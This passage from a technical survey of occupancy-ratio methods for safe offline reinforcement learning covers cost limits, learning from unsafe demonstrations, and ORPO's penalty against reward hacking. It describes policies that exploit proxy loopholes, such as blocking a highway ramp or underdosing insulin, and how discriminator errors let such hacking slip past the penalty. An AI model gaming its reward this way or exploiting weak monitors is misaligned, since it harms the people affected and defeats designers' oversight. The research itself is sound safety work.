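$$\sum_a \pi_D(a \mid s)\,w(s,a) = 1$$

SemiDICE's weights average 1 over the dataset's actions in every state, which makes them action ratios. True occupancy ratios average to the state ratio $d_\pi(s)/d_D(s)$, which can be any non-negative number. SemiDICE therefore estimates how the policy's action choices differ from those in the data, but not how often the policy visits each state relative to the data.

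The effect on a cost limit is drastic. For a cost that depends only on the state, the weights cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_D}\left[w\,C\right] = \sum_s d_D(s)\,C(s)\sum_a \pi_D(a \mid s)\,w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_D}[C]$$

The predicted cost of every policy is then the cost of the dataset. In the two-state chain from the previous section, suppose state B has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.3. The reference policy spends 14% of its time in B and the trained policy 45%. The weights give a predicted cost of 0.14 for both policies, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the trained policy exceeds the limit by 50%. If the dataset itself were over the limit, $\lambda$ would grow forever, because no change in the policy could lower the prediction.

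Other semi-gradient methods have related errors. For example, Sikchi and colleagues' f-DVL balances two loss terms with a parameter $\beta$, and its weights average $(1-\beta)/\beta$ in every state. At $\beta = 0.9$ the average is one ninth, so the method would also underestimate the dataset's cost by a factor of nine.

The error is easy to miss in ordinary offline training because weighted behavioural cloning depends only on the relative weights of the actions within a state, and those are usable. SemiDICE also earned more reward on nine standard robot datasets, with an average normalised score of 75, compared with 49 for the full-gradient method. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the full-gradient solution can give a weight of zero to every action in a recorded state, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn there. SemiDICE avoids this because its weights average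 1 within each state, so they can't all be zero.

Their fix keeps the action ratios and estimates the missing state ratio $w(s)$ separately. Once the action ratios are fixed, the balance condition determines $w(s)$, and using a convex function of $w(s)$ turns the problem into one that a network can solve from samples. The calculation applies a nonlinear function to an average over actions and next states. Replacing that average with single samples would cause bias, so another network learns the average first. Multiplying the two ratios gives the occupancy ratio. For the chain, the state ratio for B is 3.2, so the predicted cost becomes $0.141 \times 3.2 = 0.45$, which is correct.

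In 300 small random environments, Kim and colleagues confirmed that the repaired ratios satisfy the balance condition and the original SemiDICE weights do not. They then predicted the returns of SemiDICE policies on three simulated robots. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of these predictions.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE weights alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
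| With the estimated state ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| Minimax method from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The repair reduced the error by 70% to 92%. DualDICE was at some disadvantage because it needs an explicit policy, so it also depends on the cloning step. The comparison also concerns return, which these robots earn at most steps, but costs are often rare, and predicting them requires accurate ratios where data are scarce.

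CORSDICE, the full method of Kim and colleagues, alternates between training a policy on $R - \lambda C$, estimating the policy's state ratio and adjusting $\lambda$. On a benchmark of 38 tasks with robots and simulated cars, its cost stayed below the limit on every task. COptiDICE exceeded the limit on 25 tasks, and its average cost in each of the three task groups was about 1.5 to 1.8 times the limit. Kim and colleagues describe COptiDICE with the plain cost prediction, so the version they tested may not have used the upper bound.

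The clean record is partly due to how Kim and colleagues selected the results. For each method, they reported the agent with the highest return among those that satisfied the limit in the simulator, or the agent with the smallest violation if none did. The comparison is fair because they did this for every method, but a designer with only a dataset couldn't select agents by their true cost.

Discounting causes a further mismatch, because the ratios predict discounted cost while the benchmark adds up cost over a whole episode without discounting. Converting one limit to the other assumes that cost is constant over time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, harm at step 500 counts for about 0.7% as much as the same harm at the start. A policy that behaves well early and badly later can therefore meet the discounted limit and still do more harm than the designer intended.

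With a diffusion model as its policy, CORSDICE also met tighter cost limits on all 26 tasks tested. FISOR, a competing diffusion method, met them too. Its costs were usually lower than CORSDICE's, and its returns were slightly lower on two of the three groups of tasks.

### Subtracting unsafe behaviour

A cost limit requires someone to write down the cost. Sometimes designers only have examples of bad behaviour, such as recordings from cars that crashed, and a larger mixed dataset that nobody has labelled. As in the earlier discussion of mixed data, let $\mu_S$ be the distribution of safe behaviour, $\mu_N$ that of unsafe behaviour and $\mu_U$ that of the unlabelled mixture. If $u$ is the unsafe share of the mixture, then

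$$\mu_S = \frac{\mu_U - u\,\mu_N}{1-u}$$

*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy to match this difference. Maximising the KL divergence from the unsafe examples would be the more obvious approach, but that objective has no upper limit.

The difficulty is that nobody knows $u$. SafeDICE trains a discriminator to estimate $\mu_N/\mu_U$ and rewards the policy with the logarithm of

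$$\frac{\mu_S}{\mu_U} = \frac{1 - u\,(\mu_N/\mu_U)}{1-u}$$

If the true share is 0.2, a pair that occurs only in unsafe behaviour has $\mu_N/\mu_U = 5$, and the formula correctly gives zero. With an assumed share of 0.1, it gives 0.56, compared with 1.11 for a completely safe pair, so unsafe behaviour gets half the weight of safe behaviour. With an assumed share of 0.3, the result is negative, so its logarithm is undefined.

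Jang and colleagues set the share to the smallest value of $\mu_U/\mu_N$ over all pairs. Since

$$\frac{\mu_U}{\mu_N} = u + (1-u)\,\frac{\mu_S}{\mu_N}$$

this can't fall below $u$, and it equals $u$ if some unsafe behaviour never occurs in safe operation. If safe behaviour occurs there at a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the unsafe rate, the recovered distribution is wrong by about $\epsilon$ at most in total variation. The formula also keeps the logarithm well defined, so no hyperparameter search is necessary. In tests on simulated control tasks, SafeDICE satisfied the cost constraints better than the methods it was compared with, without a loss of reward.

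But this argument assumes exact ratios, and the smallest of many estimates is usually too small. Suppose 1,000 purely unsafe pairs have a true ratio of 0.2 and the estimates have independent errors of 0.1 nats. The lowest estimate will be around 0.145. If that estimate is used as the share, a purely unsafe pair keeps about 27% of the weight of a safe one instead of zero. The error is permissive and grows with the number of pairs searched.

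### A threshold that needs only the ordering

Seo and colleagues' DexDICE starts from safe demonstrations instead of unsafe ones, and doesn't need to know the share. It combines them with demonstrations that perform well but may be unsafe, and with a larger unlabelled dataset. The aim is to match the high-performing behaviour as closely as possible while visiting only pairs that safe behaviour also visits. This coverage requirement doesn't restrict how often the policy visits a permitted pair, so the trained policy need not copy a cautious driver's slowness.

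To decide which pairs to permit, Seo and colleagues train a discriminator to estimate the safe-to-unlabelled ratio $\mu_S/\mu_U$. The ideal test would compare safe with unsafe behaviour, through $\rho = \mu_S/\mu_N$. As noted earlier, the two ratios put pairs in the same order. If $\eta$ is the safe share of the unlabelled data, permitting all pairs with $\rho \ge t$ is therefore the same as permitting all pairs with

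$$\frac{\mu_S}{\mu_U} \ge \frac{t}{\eta t + 1 - \eta}$$

The unknown share affects only this cut-off, but the effect can be large. For $t = 10$, the cut-off is 5.3 if a tenth of the unlabelled data is safe, 1.8 if half is, and 1.1 if nine tenths are. A designer who assumes one half when the true share is a tenth would set the cut-off at 1.8 and admit pairs only twice as common in safe behaviour as in unsafe. If the true share is nine tenths, a cut-off of 1.8 rejects everything, because the ratio can't exceed 1.11.

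DexDICE ranks the pairs in the safe demonstrations by estimated ratio and sets the cut-off to reject a chosen fraction $\kappa$ of them, 1% in the main experiments. Any error that preserves the order, such as halving every log-ratio, leaves the permitted set unchanged. Underestimating large ratios, the most common fault of discriminators, is therefore harmless here unless it also changes the order.

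The share of safe data in the unlabelled set still affects how easily noise can change the ranking. When a tenth of the unlabelled data is safe, a pair ten times as common in safe behaviour as in unsafe behaviour has a ratio of 5.3, and a pair that occurs only in safe behaviour has a ratio of 10, so a discriminator can easily tell them apart. When nine tenths are safe, the ratios are 1.10 and 1.11, and a small estimation error can reverse their order. The quantile does not reveal such errors, because it controls how many safe pairs the rule rejects but not how many unsafe pairs it admits.

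Seo and colleagues prove that a policy confined exactly to the permitted set never enters the unsafe region, with high probability over the training data. The proof requires the discriminator's error to be small at every pair, a much stronger condition than a small average error. It also assumes that everything within the range of the safe demonstrations is safe. This assumption fails for a trusted policy that causes an accident once in a million steps, because its accidents lie within its own range of behaviour.

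Finally, $\kappa$ must exceed a minimum by a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of safe pairs. With 10,000 independent pairs, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01, which is as large as the $\kappa$ used in the experiments.

DexDICE's deployed policy doesn't meet the theorem's central condition. Training multiplies the weight of permitted pairs by $e^{\lambda}$, which leaves some weight on other pairs for any finite $\lambda$. Behavioural cloning then fits a Gaussian policy, which gives every action some probability. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They can reduce it by moving each proposed action to a permitted one at deployment, but the policy may reach states where no action is permitted.

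Their tests used the same 38 tasks as CORSDICE, with new labels for safe and high-performing trajectories. Each method received ten trajectories of each kind and the full unlabelled dataset. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost was within the limit.

| Method | Use of the safe demonstrations | Safe tasks | Tasks with the best return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | Permitted set, with the balance condition | 31 | 19 |
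| DemoDICE-S | Penalty for deviating from their distribution | 32 | 9 |
| Filtered cloning | Cloning of permitted pairs only | 19 | 5 |

DexDICE usually achieved higher reward than DemoDICE-S, which penalises divergence from the safe demonstrations, but it was no safer. Filtered cloning uses the same kind of permitted set and exceeded the cost limit on half of the tasks. Choosing safe-looking records to imitate is evidently not enough, perhaps because small errors take the policy to states that those records do not cover. DexDICE's average cost was around two thirds of the limit, so its policies caused harm, unlike the ideal policy in the theorem. With only two safe demonstrations, it could no longer estimate the permitted set reliably.

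Seo and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot on 114 episodes that a person drove by joystick, ten of them deliberately cautious and ten deliberately fast. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, in about 17 seconds, and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the cautious episodes took 36 seconds and succeeded in eight trials. DemoDICE-U, a variant of the distribution-matching method that uses the unlabelled data, was as fast as DexDICE and also succeeded in eight trials, but it was too close to obstacles 0.7% of the time. With no violations in ten trials, the true share of trials with a violation could still be as high as a quarter, at 95% confidence.

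## Penalising estimated occupancy shift to prevent reward hacking

Cost limits and recordings of unsafe behaviour only help if someone has recognised the harm in advance. Often a designer has only a reward that looked reasonable when it was written and later turns out to have a loophole. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) guards against this by penalising the estimated shift in occupancy itself. A 2023 workshop paper of the same title had already tried the method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), on a gridworld and simulated vehicles. *Correlated Proxies*, the final version of the work, replaces the original KL penalty with a chi-squared one and proves that an exact penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on the true reward. In practice ORPO has to learn the occupancy ratio, so the protection depends on a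 discriminator.

### A proxy that stops tracking the true reward

The designer intends a reward $R$ but writes down a proxy reward $\tilde R$. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw explains why it is hard to define when optimising $\tilde R$ counts as reward hacking. If a proxy is unrelated to the goal, its failure isn't interesting, because it was never worth optimising. Also, almost every proxy leads to a policy slightly worse than the best possible one.

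The reference policy settles both questions. It stands for the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour in the data from which a program learned it. Laidlaw and colleagues call $\tilde R$ an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward over the reference policy's state-action pairs is $r > 0$:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

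Here $J(\pi,R)$ is the average of $R$ under the occupancy of $\pi$, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

Learned rewards usually fit this definition. If the mean squared error of $\tilde R$ on the reference policy's data is at most a tenth of the variance of $R$, their correlation is at least 0.9. But this correlation is an average over that data, so behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows hardly affects it. Liu, Sun and Zheng note that the two rewards can differ by any amount where the reference policy never goes.

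### A lower bound on the true reward

Theorem 5.1 in *Correlated Proxies* applies to every policy $\pi$ that satisfies coverage:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can measure. The right side depends only on the proxy reward, the divergence and the correlation.

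To prove this, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward is $\tilde Z - rZ$, which has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ to $\mu_\pi$ can change the mean of any function by at most its standard deviation under $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The uncorrelated part can therefore contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy's improvement, and the rest must come from the true reward.

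For a small example, suppose a worker robot can do three things, and each episode lasts one step.

| Behaviour | Reference policy's share | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor work | 49.5% | −1 | −1 |
| Exploiting a loophole | 1% | −5 | 5 |

Both rewards have a standard deviation of 1.11, and their correlation is 0.6. We can compare a policy that replaces all poor work with good work and a policy that always exploits the loophole.

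| Policy | Gain in proxy reward | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work instead of poor | 0.99 | 0.99 | at least +0.17 | +0.99 |
| Always the loophole | 4.95 | 99 | at least −6.5 | −4.95 |

On proxy reward alone, the policy that exploits the loophole beats the genuinely improved policy by a factor of five. With the penalty, the exploiting policy scores far below the reference policy, while the improved policy scores slightly above it. However, the guarantee is loose, covering only about a sixth of the improved policy's actual gain.

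The theorem guarantees even less improvement when the proxy is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, never exceeds $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$. This factor is one third at a correlation of $r = 0.6$ and about one tenth at $r = 0.2$. They also construct environments where some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. Maximising the bound in these environments leaves the policy unchanged, so it is safe but brings no improvement.

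### Small changes in insulin

One of the test environments shows why a penalty on actions doesn't have the same effect as a penalty on occupancy shift. A policy controls the insulin supply of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk. The proxy reward mainly reflects the cost of treatment, so a policy can raise the proxy reward by giving too little insulin. The reference policy imitates a conventional feedback controller that the simulator's designers tuned.

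Suppose, to simplify, that the reference policy's doses vary independently around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and that the trained policy gives half a unit less per dose on average. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.125 nats. After 100 doses, the patient has received 50 units less on average, which is five times the 10-unit standard deviation of the reference policy's total. The reference policy almost never puts a patient in that condition, and the KL divergence between the two totals is 12.5 nats. The true drift would be smaller because the body clears insulin and a real controller reacts to high blood sugar, but blood sugar still depends on many past doses.

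An action penalty strong enough to prevent this drift also blocks changes that would help. Laidlaw and colleagues tested action penalties in the glucose simulator with 21 combinations of divergence and penalty strength. The median policy did not beat the reference policy in any of them. Weak penalties allowed reward hacking, and stronger ones led to policies that were about as good as the reference or somewhat worse.

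### From the bound to a reward signal

ORPO maximises $J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\text{ref}})}$. By the theorem, the right penalty strength is $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but a designer who can't observe the true reward doesn't know $r$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, not a penalty on a whole distribution. By the rule that links imitation rewards to divergences, spending slightly more time at a point with occupancy ratio $w$ raises the chi-squared divergence at a rate of $2w$, and its square root at a rate of $w/\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting $\lambda$ times this rate from the reward at each step therefore gives the policy the correct gradient. Each round of training has five steps:

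1. Run the current policy and the reference policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator $d(s,a)$ to tell the two sets of state-action pairs apart, so that its output approaches the log-ratio.
3. Estimate the divergence $\hat\chi^2$ as the average of $e^{d(s,a)}-1$ over the current policy's pairs.
4. Replace each reward with $\tilde R(s,a) - \dfrac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\left(e^{d(s,a)}-1\right)$.
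5. Update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small.

For the KL version, the penalty is $\lambda\,d(s,a)$. If the reward depends only on the state, the discriminator can ignore the action, and the theorem still holds for state occupancies.

To guard against extreme outputs in the chi-squared version, Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty term to a fixed range, because without clipping, numerical errors stopped training. They also discard the highest and lowest 1% of values when averaging $e^{d}-1$.

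Both safeguards discard information about large ratios. In the earlier example where the policy spends 1% of its time at a ratio of 1,024, the trimmed average would leave out those points and miss their contribution of 10.24 to the divergence. This doesn't weaken the penalty, since a smaller $\hat\chi^2$ in the denominator makes it larger, but anyone who used the trimmed average to monitor the policy would conclude that it had hardly changed. Clipping, however, weakens the penalty, because a higher ratio adds no penalty beyond the limit. In a pandemic simulator, the limit was 0.1, only slightly more than the 0.08 listed as the proxy reward's standard deviation.

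### Errors in an exponent

If the discriminator's output is 2 nats too low in some region, the chi-squared penalty there is about 7.4 times too small, because $e^2 \approx 7.4$. For a true ratio of 1,024, $e^d-1$ falls from 1,023 to 138. The same error lowers the KL penalty only from $6.9\lambda$ to $4.9\lambda$.

If every discriminator output is 2 nats too low, the estimated divergence $\hat\chi^2$ also falls. Dividing by its square root then cancels part of the error, and when large ratios dominate, the penalty is only about 2.7 times too small. ORPO is therefore more sensitive to errors in a single region than to errors that affect all regions equally. If the discriminator greatly overestimates the ratio at a few percent of the points, $\hat\chi^2$ rises, and dividing by its larger square root weakens the penalty everywhere else.

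Errors in opposite directions do not cancel either. If the errors in the log-ratio are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average estimated ratio is about 65% too high, because exponentiating raises the overestimates more than it lowers the underestimates. A designer who looked only at the average would think the penalty was too strict, even as the policy moved towards the points where it was too weak.

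The robot example shows that the guarantee can fail when the divergence is underestimated. The policy that always exploits the loophole has a ratio of 100. If the discriminator's output is 2 nats too low, the estimated ratio is 13.5 and the estimated divergence is 12.5 instead of 99. Using this estimate in the theorem gives an apparent guarantee that true reward improves by 3.0, when it actually falls by 4.95. Even after the penalty, exploiting the loophole scores much better than doing the task as intended, so training would lead the robot to exploit it. The inequality holds only for the true divergence or a known upper bound on it, and samples alone can't provide such a bound in general.

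Lack of coverage causes a different problem. If the reference policy never exploited the loophole, the proxy and true rewards would agree perfectly on everything it did, so their correlation would be 1 and the theoretical penalty strength $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ would be zero. The theorem wouldn't apply to a policy that uses the loophole, because that policy's divergence from the reference would be infinite. ORPO would still compute a penalty, since a discriminator always returns a finite number, but the theory doesn't connect that number to the true reward.

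### Results in four simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in the glucose simulator and three other environments that don't involve language models. In the traffic simulator, a policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true reward increases as commutes get shorter, while the proxy increases with average speed. A policy can exploit the proxy by stopping a car on the ramp indefinitely, which keeps the highway clear but traps everyone behind that car. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In a small gridworld, a robot has to water tomatoes, but all the tomatoes look watered from one square with a sprinkler.

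The reference policies for traffic, glucose and the pandemic imitate existing controllers or strategies, and training started from these policies. The gridworld's reference policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10% of the time. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, plus or minus the standard deviation, for chi-squared penalties at their best strengths.

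| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.4 ± 3.5 | −29.6 ± 6.9 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Action penalty | −1.29 ± 0.12 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 13.1 | 6.24 ± 0.10 |
| State occupancy penalty | −2.18 ± 0.42 | −10.68 ± 0.17 | −54.3 ± 1.3 | 9.07 ± 0.07 |
| State-action occupancy penalty | −1.15 ± 0.06 | −11.17 ± 0.19 | −47.5 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.12 |
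| True reward instead of proxy | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

In every environment, the policies hacked the reward when trained without a penalty and beat the reference policy when trained with the state-action occupancy penalty. In the traffic and glucose environments, this penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In the tomato environment, it did better than training on the true reward, so the latter evidently hadn't found the best policy. In the pandemic simulator, the better of the two occupancy penalties closed only 16% of the gap.

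Occupancy penalties beat action penalties by a large margin for glucose and tomatoes but only a small one for traffic, about the size of the variation between seeds. Penalising occupancy instead of actions mattered more than the choice of divergence. With a KL penalty on state-action occupancy, the glucose policy reached −48.9, almost matching chi-squared, and a KL penalty on state occupancy gave the best penalised result in the pandemic simulator, −10.24. Chi-squared did much better only on the tomatoes. KL penalties are also less sensitive to errors in the discriminator, so the theorem supports chi-squared more strongly than the results in these four environments do.

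Early stopping was the main alternative without a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the proxy and kept the policy from the iteration with the highest true reward. This did worse than occupancy penalties everywhere except in the pandemic simulator, where it reached −9.18, though with a standard deviation of 3.86. Designers could not use this version because it requires knowing the true reward.

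The reverse method first trains a policy that hacks the reward, then rewards a new policy for moving away from the first policy's occupancy. The new policies did much better than the hacking ones, but with state-action occupancy only the traffic policy beat the reference policy. The glucose policy scored −93. Because the method only moves a new policy away from one known failure, the policy can still fail in other ways.

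### Choosing the penalty strength

The best penalty strengths in the table were chosen by comparing policies on their true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng object that nobody could do this in practice, since the method is meant for cases where the true reward is unknown. The glucose results for the state-action chi-squared penalty show that the choice of strength matters a lot.

| Penalty strength | True reward (thousands) |
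|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −164.0 ± 3.5 |
| 0.001 | −127.0 ± 5.9 |
| 0.0025 | −93.3 ± 9.3 |
| 0.005 | −55.2 ± 0.7 |
| 0.01 | −47.5 ± 0.6 |
| 0.025 | −50.9 ± 2.3 |
| 0.05 | −113.3 ± 32.8 |

Only three of the seven strengths gave a better policy than the reference. In the last row, the median policy did much worse than the reference policy's −72.6, although an exact penalty that strong should have kept it close to the reference, where training began. The KL penalty showed the same pattern at high strengths. The errors in the learned penalty probably grew with its strength until they outweighed everything else the policy could learn from. A designer therefore can't simply choose a very strong penalty to be safe.

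In traffic, the transition to reward hacking was abrupt. At half the best strength, the median reward was still good at −1.35, but the standard deviation was 30.3, so at least one of the five runs had hacked the reward badly. At a quarter of the best strength, the median run also hacked the reward badly.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing the penalty strength without using the true reward. The designer trains policies at many strengths and picks the one at which the divergence drops most sharply compared with the next weaker setting. They tested this with KL penalties and found the resulting rewards close to the best ones. With state-action occupancy, the rule worked well for traffic, the pandemic and the tomatoes. For glucose it gave −181.6, about two and a half times as bad as the reference policy and a clear case of reward hacking by their own definition. The state-only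 version gave −158.7. The rule also depends on the discriminator, because the designer has only an estimate of the divergence.

Other settings mattered less. Making the clipping limit ten times higher or lower barely changed the results, so in these environments the penalty apparently didn't have to reflect the most extreme ratios accurately, as long as it was large enough to discourage occupancy shift. Training the policy before the discriminator in each round means the penalty is always based on the previous policy. This made little difference except in the pandemic simulator, where the reward fell from −10.68 to −11.51 and varied more between seeds.

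### Evidence that the ratios were right

Laidlaw and colleagues made one direct check of the discriminator's accuracy. For a policy trained with ORPO in the glucose simulator, they plotted the discriminator's output against the exact log-ratio of the two policies' state occupancies and found that the output approximated the log-ratio well.

This is real evidence, and the test was demanding in one respect, because training favours underestimated ratios and serious underestimates should therefore show up in the states the trained policy visits. But the check covers only one environment and one policy, whose penalty had already worked. It doesn't cover policies that hack the reward, where the ratios are largest, or the middle of training, when the discriminator has to track a changing policy. It also tests only state ratios, whereas the best glucose result used state-action pairs. Finally, an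 error of 1 nat can look small on a plot of log-ratios, but it changes the penalty by a factor of 2.7.

A second experiment tests the estimates indirectly. Laidlaw and colleagues divided every training run into ten segments and measured how well each divergence separated the segments with reward hacking from the rest. The table gives the probability that a random segment with hacking has a higher divergence than a random segment without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

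| Divergence | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL between action distributions | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| KL between occupancies | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The estimated occupancy divergence was the better warning sign in all four environments, by a large margin for glucose. Halving every estimate would leave these scores unchanged, so a designer could use the divergence as an alarm even if its scale were wrong. For the same reason, the scores don't show whether the penalty was the size the theorem requires. That depends on how fully each round trains the discriminator, and Liu, Sun and Zheng later found this training inadequate in the published code.

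## What a re-examination found about the discriminator

ORPO's protection depends on its discriminator, whose accuracy has been checked directly in only one environment. Liu, Sun and Zheng reran the published code and found that the discriminator's loss barely changed during training in the traffic simulator. When they trained the discriminator for much longer, the new policies spent less time in states absent from the reference data but earned less true reward in two of four environments. It is also unclear whether the longer training made the ratios more accurate.

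### A loss that stayed near 1.4

In traffic, the discriminator's loss stayed at around 1.4, its value before any training, through every round of policy training. A discriminator that can only guess has a loss of $2\log 2$, about 1.386. It outputs zero everywhere, so its estimated ratio is $e^0 = 1$ at every point and its estimated chi-squared divergence is 0. A designer who relied on that estimate would conclude that the policy had not moved.

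Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute the flat loss to the small number of gradient updates in each round. In the traffic simulator, they increased training to 200 passes over 40,000 samples from each policy, and the loss within a round fell from about 1.4 to below 0.2. At a loss of 0.2, the discriminator typically assigns about 90% probability to the correct source. Long training brought little improvement in the other two simulators, so they stopped after 20 passes for glucose and 15 for pandemic.

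A discriminator can have a loss near 1.386 even when it is fully trained. If the two policies behave alike, no discriminator can do better, and ORPO's traffic policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. Even a dangerous difference between the policies may barely affect the loss. Suppose they match except in a region where the trained policy spends 1% of its time and the density ratio is 1,024. A perfect discriminator would then have a loss of 1.379, which is hard to tell from 1.386 on a plot, although the chi-squared divergence is about 10.

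The original traffic results also show that the discriminator can't have been useless. Laidlaw and colleagues reported a true reward of −57,400 without a penalty and −1,150 with one. If the discriminator had always output exactly zero, the penalty would have had no effect and the policy would have hacked the reward.

A barely trained discriminator can still help because ORPO divides the penalty by the square root of the estimated divergence. If the discriminator's outputs average 0.01 nats and reach 0.1 in one region, they can change its loss by only a few thousandths. But the penalty in that region is about $\lambda$, its full strength, so the outputs can steer the policy in a useful direction even if the estimated ratios are far too small.

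### Results with fuller training

Liu, Sun and Zheng use the name ORPO* for ORPO with longer discriminator training. They compared it with ORPO and with their own method, max-min optimisation, which uses the same longer training. The table gives true rewards, training times and the unseen mass, the share of the trained policy's time spent at points absent from the reference samples.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
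|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| True reward, ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
| True reward, ORPO* | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 |
| True reward, max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 |
| Unseen mass, ORPO | $3.82 \times 10^{-4}$ | None detected | None detected | $2.50 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Unseen mass, ORPO* | $1.84 \times 10^{-4}$ | None detected | None detected | $3.09 \times 10^{-5}$ |
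| Training time, ORPO | 5 hours | 14 hours | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| Training time, ORPO* | 10 hours | 19 hours | 37 hours | 1 hour |

Fuller training halved the unseen mass in traffic and cut it by 88% in the tomato gridworld, but it also reduced the policy's improvement over the reference policy by more than a third in both environments. In glucose, training took five times as long and the reward rose by only 1,400, not much more than the reported uncertainty.

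The strongest evidence for ORPO* comes from the pandemic simulator. ORPO raised the proxy reward from −12.01 to −10.61 but lowered the true reward to −12.84, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. ORPO* scored −11.06 on both rewards because its policy incurred none of the political cost that the proxy leaves out. However, Laidlaw and colleagues originally reported that ORPO improved on the reference policy in this simulator, so part of the contrast between ORPO and ORPO* comes from the rerun's failure to reproduce that improvement.

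Liu, Sun and Zheng also scored each policy on alternative rewards that randomly weighted features such as commute time and acceleration. They used 1,000 sets of weights at each level of correlation with the proxy. ORPO*'s scores varied less than ORPO's in both traffic and the pandemic. Its average score was higher at nearly every correlation in the pandemic, but only near 0.7 and 0.9 in traffic. These scores don't depend on estimated ratios at the points the policy visits, so they are better evidence for ORPO* than scores calculated from the discriminator.

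In the gridworld, ORPO* did worse than ORPO on alternative rewards at every correlation. That test used only 20 rewards per policy, made by adding noise to the proxy. It kept the original proxy reward for pairs missing from the reference data, which favours a policy that exploits the proxy on those pairs.

It is also unclear what fuller training meant in the gridworld. The max-min method counts visits there instead of training a discriminator, and the listed discriminator settings don't include the gridworld. ORPO and ORPO* also both took about an hour. ORPO* may therefore have replaced the discriminator with counts. If so, the gridworld result compares a learned ratio with one calculated from visit counts, and the policy that used counts earned less, although counting is the more direct estimate.

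### Learning or memorising

The discriminator's loss on the traffic task fell from 1.4 to below 0.2, for at least two possible reasons. The discriminator may have found a real difference between the policies, or it may have memorised the samples. If the difference is real, the policy had moved far from the reference policy despite the penalty. In the two-Gaussian problem, a minimum loss of 0.2 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 6 nats. A real difference could still be harmless, such as a slightly narrower spread of accelerations.

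The network could plausibly have memorised its training samples. It has more than 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and it trained for 200 passes over 80,000 samples. Consecutive steps of an episode are also similar, so recognising a few hundred episodes may be enough to classify most of the steps.

The pseudocode for the max-min method collects the reference trajectories once, before training starts, which makes them easier for the discriminator to memorise. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm collects new ones in every round. Testing the discriminator on trajectories it had not trained on would show whether it had memorised its samples, but Liu, Sun and Zheng report no loss on such trajectories in their account of its training.

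Memorisation would make the penalty wrong in a different way. Suppose the two policies are identical and the discriminator memorises its samples until the loss is 0.2. If its outputs all have the same magnitude, the output at each of the trained policy's points is about 2.25 nats. The estimated ratio at those points is then 9.5, and the estimated chi-squared divergence is 8.5. The correct values are 1 and 0.

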